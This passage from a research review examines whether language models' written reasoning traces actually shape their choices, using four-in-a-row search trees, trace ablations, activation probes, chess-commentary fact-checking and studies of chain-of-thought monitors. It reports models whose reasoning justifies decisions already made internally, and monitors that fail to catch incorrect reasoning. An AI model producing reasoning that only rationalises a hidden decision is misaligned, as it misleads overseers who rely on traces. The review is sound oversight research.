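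### Wide search helps, and the deep lines predict little

Models that wrote larger trees won more often, both overall and within families such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The clearest case is GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which played at medium and high reasoning settings. With the same weights, the high setting produced larger trees and more wins. But it also gave the model more room to read the board and look for threats, so this comparison can't show that the extra branches helped.

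The trees were shallow. The longest line in a trace averaged 1.78 plies (a ply is one move by one player), and the averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Earlier research on the same game had inferred a depth of 4 to 6 plies for people. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, likewise set their model of an expert player to a depth of about 5, based on people who had played for hours. But the human figures come from fitting a search model to people's moves, while the figures for language models count what the models wrote down. People might also record fewer plies if they had to write out every line.

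When Chen and colleagues controlled for breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, depth did not significantly predict its win rate ($p=0.82$), while breadth remained a clear predictor ($p=0.0025$). The analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth, because it covered only 14 models and depth and breadth tended to rise together.

The comparison of rules uses far more data. The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models that had enough usable trees. The myopic rule alone predicted the move correctly on 1,236 turns, and the full-tree rule alone did so on 512. The fitted $\gamma$ was close to zero for every model.

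Myopic play in this sense still takes the opponent into account, because the function $h$ counts the opponent's threats on the board. Models that gave these threats more weight relative to their own threats won more games. Three unblocked pieces in a row, for example, show that the opponent is about to win, without any need to simulate the next move. In this report's terms, $h$ is a simple amortised answer, and the models' moves fit $h$ better than they fit the simulations the models had written.

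The candidate moves in the tree were informative, though the deep lines were not. Every rule that used the tree did better than one that scored all legal moves with $h$. The advantage was largest for models that considered few candidates, since choosing which moves to list is then most of the decision.

### Cutting paragraphs out of the trace

A good fit doesn't show that the text influenced the move. For three of the models, Chen and colleagues therefore removed parts of the trace and had the model choose again. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by its role, its candidate and the depth of each simulated move. The tested model then received its own edited reasoning, with the reasoning section closed, and had at most 64 tokens to give a move, so it could not rethink at length.

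The table shows how often each of the three models changed its move. As a control, the researchers made the same cuts to the largest branch about a move the model had not chosen.

| Edit | Chosen move's branch | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the final decision and the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Then restore paragraphs that simulate only the model's first move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
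| Then also restore paragraphs that simulate only the opponent's reply | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. Cutting the text about the chosen move changed up to 60% of decisions, so that text matters. But two of the models played the same move more than 60% of the time even when that move's whole branch was removed, so they must have found it from the board or from the remaining text.

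Chen and colleagues conclude that deep look-ahead has a negligible effect on the choice of move, but their rule for restoring paragraphs makes this less certain. They restored a paragraph if the only moves it simulated were first moves, even if it compared candidates or gave a verdict such as "(1,4) looks strongest". The model may have reached such a verdict by following a line three plies deep in a paragraph they left out. The experiment therefore shows only that the models can do without the deep lines once the verdicts and comparisons are in the text.

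An experimenter could test that by cutting the trace just before the first verdict, changing the outcome of a deep line and letting the model continue writing. If the verdict changed to match, the written look-ahead had some influence on it.

Edited traces can also mislead because a model may copy the answer stated in the trace instead of following the steps. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the last third of worked solutions to school-maths problems, and the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that read them fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first deleted the sentence that states the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the model had mostly been copying the stated answer. Chen and colleagues always removed the final decision, which avoids the most obvious form of this problem, but a model can still copy its answer from a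 restored verdict. Larger models copy less. When correct steps ended in a wrong answer line, a 14-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line 30% of the time and a 32-billion-parameter model about 1% of the time.

### Is the tree right, and is the score right?

The extraction is good enough for the main comparison. A person also converted 140 of the traces by hand, and GPT-5's tree was identical to the hand-made one in 75% of cases. Most of the others differed by a single move. GPT-5 found the right maximum depth in 98.6% of traces. It recovered 97.3% of the candidates but only 83.7% of the moves at depth 4, which puts the full-tree rule at a small disadvantage but is unlikely to explain why that rule lost for every model.

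The scoring function is a more serious concern. If $h$ misjudges positions deep in the tree, backing up its values will spoil the predictions even for a model that does use its look-ahead. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general function, which counted every mix of the two sides' pieces in each window of four cells. The myopic rule still fitted better for all 13 models, but $\gamma$ was no longer near zero for every model. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at the high setting, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at the medium setting. In the example with A and B, a $\gamma$ of 0.44 would switch the choice to B.

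Neither function accounts for trees that explore some moves more deeply than others. Suppose move A is worth 3 and move B is worth 2 before the opponent replies. A trace considers one reply to A, which lowers its value to 1, but mentions B without considering a reply. The full-tree rule then predicts B, because it compares A after the opponent has added a piece with B before the opponent has done so. Models probably examine the moves they are inclined to play, so the rule would tend to predict the wrong move for a model that had looked ahead sensibly. The fitted weights may partly correct for this.

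Chen and colleagues also generated artificial choices from each rule, and their method identified the right rule for 12 of the 13 models. The method can therefore tell the two rules apart, but a real model may follow neither. It may base its move on its own written judgement of a line ("then I win"), which the analysis replaces with $h$.

### Decisions that form outside the text

The trace may also record a choice the model has already made. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would call a software tool. In some cases the probe succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations towards the other decision flipped the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

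How early a model decides on its answer depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at every point in their reasoning, using a probe on the activations, a prompt that forced the model to answer at once, and a monitor (another language model) that saw only the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor was. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together for DeepSeek-R1, as would be expected if the model was working out the answer while it wrote. GPT-OSS showed a similar but weaker contrast between the two kinds of question.

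Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied only traces in which the reasoning had made a real difference. They cut each trace after every sentence and forced the model to answer. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, on average nearer the middle of the trace than the end. One Gemma model typically settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of its text. Much of the text after the jump looked like careful rechecking but left the answer unchanged. GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in 95% of runs when they altered a fifth of the numbers after the jump, but in only 61% when they altered a fifth of the numbers before it and dropped the rest of the text.

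These results need not conflict with Boppana and colleagues' finding that backtracking occurs almost only in responses where the model's internal confidence shifts a lot, because backtracking can indicate that the model found the question hard even if a particular "let me check" near the end has no effect.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into a correct solution, removed everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B went on to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kind of error matters little, since changed numbers misled the model in 64.5% of cases on multi-step arithmetic from the hard set, about 16 times as often as in school maths. A model trained on a stronger model's reasoning was much less likely to follow the error. Jia and Mu infer that models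 ignore their own reasoning on easy tasks. But a model that rejects a wrong step may still have used the correct ones, so the low figures set only a loose limit on how much the written reasoning affects the answer.

Four-in-a-row positions also differ in difficulty, and Chen and colleagues did not analyze easy and hard ones separately. A player can find an immediate win or a forced block without looking many moves ahead. The written look-ahead might matter more in positions that require deeper search, and an average over all turns would hide that.

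### Recovering a masked move

Parfenova's experiment with masked moves is a different test, of whether an explanation contains a reason for the particular move. Two models, called decoders, tried to guess the moves GPT-4.1-mini had made. The table gives the share they guessed correctly on 50 of the 200 endgame puzzles.

| What the decoder sees | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
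| Masked explanation only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The masked explanation added so little that its effect could be due to chance. Nearly all the information about the move was in the notation that Parfenova had deleted. But the decoders were weak and often failed to produce a readable move from masked text, so a stronger chess player might get more out of the same explanations.

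When GPT-4.1-mini was the decoder, it recovered 38% to 40% of its own moves across all 200 puzzles. No run showed it only the position, so the higher rate may only mean that it chose the same move twice from the position alone. It recovered the correct solution in only 6% to 9% of cases, as expected, since it had originally solved fewer than a tenth of the puzzles.

In Parfenova's test, the harm from unrelated explanations amounted to 8 or 9 puzzles out of 50 for brief and calculation-style texts, and 3 for teaching-style texts, which could be chance. The puzzle's own explanation, with the move thoroughly masked, did not reliably change the solution's rank. Qwen2.5-32B, which ranked the moves, had not written the explanations, so these results show only how explanations affect a model that reads them, not how they affected their author.

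### Checking the claims with chess tools

Whether a line is true is a separate question from whether it influenced the move, and in chess a program can check much of what a line claims. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) gave models a position and a move and asked for a commentary. A language model then split each commentary into small claims and checked them with more than 15 tools, including Stockfish and functions that list the pieces attacking a square. According to the commentary in one example, moving the queen to e4 centralises it, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to enter along the e-file. Only the first claim is true, because the queen doesn't attack b4 and a pawn on e5 blocks the file.

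Without tools, the models made false claims at rates from 10.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 55.5% (Qwen3-8B). Access to tools lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 22.0% to 9.2%. GPT-5.4 criticised only 5 of the test's 41 bad moves without tools but all 41 with them, since it could then repeat the engine's verdict.

The strongest models rarely misplaced a piece on the current board. Their errors came mostly in longer variations, where the commentary described the position incorrectly after a few moves. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) similarly reports that extra training made a model's chess commentary more accurate overall, but the commentary also contained longer variations, and the model still had difficulty tracking the board through them.

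This suggests a more charitable reading of the four-in-a-row results. Chen and colleagues point out that if a model's predictions get less reliable with depth, it may have sensibly learned to ignore the deep ones. Rewarding such a model for acting on its deep predictions could make it play worse until those predictions improve. Most of the models they analysed date from 2025, and newer ones may be better both at predicting deep moves and at acting on those predictions.

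The checker misses some false claims. Four experienced chess players agreed with 83% to 94% of its rejections but only 14% to 57% of its acceptances. Of 29 claims that all four players were confident were false, it missed 21% with tools and 48% without them. A judge that doesn't check each claim does much worse. Hebbar and colleagues found 451 commentaries in which at least half of the checkable claims were false, and an earlier method, in which a language model scored each commentary as a whole, gave a third of them at least 4 out of 5 for relevance.

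### What a reader may infer

A reader can learn a fair amount from a trace about which moves the model considered. The candidate list improved the predictions for every model that Chen and colleagues analysed, and a short list is more informative than a long one. The reader can also check the stated lines, by hand or with tools, but a line's accuracy doesn't show whether it influenced the move. Dyna-Mind's Sim Score has the same limitation, since it doesn't test whether the agent relied on its predictions.

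A language model writes from left to right, so a line that comes after the move can't have caused the model to write that move. Such a line, as in QUEEN's published example, can only be a justification or a separate prediction. A line that comes before the move may have contributed to it, but finding out requires an experiment. If the line contradicts the move, something other than a sound reading of that line must have decided the move.

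The difficulty of the problem also helps show whether the trace matters. If a model can give the same answer without writing anything, its trace is weak evidence of how it got there. If it fails without the trace, the answer probably depends on the text, though not necessarily in the way the text describes. Puduppully and colleagues point out that a monitor can read a trace the model needed and still see the wrong derivation.

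*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that a reader can identify the steps that mattered reasonably well in responses that end in a wrong answer, but hardly at all in correct ones. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know why a model chose a strong move.

An automated monitor must be validated on the specific thing it is meant to detect. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), three OpenAI models graded analyses of security flaws as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The graders saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, they matched the human grade in 42% of cases, while always answering "correct" would have matched it in 53%. Across three models' analyses, they graded only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. In another test,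 a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after the prompt cited an authority. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success is not evidence that the reasoning text helped.

Li and colleagues also distinguish the raw trace from the summary that a provider may publish in its place. A summary can leave out hesitation and abandoned lines, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, so a reader can't be sure which moves the model considered. Chen and colleagues had to exclude nearly half of their models because only summaries were available.
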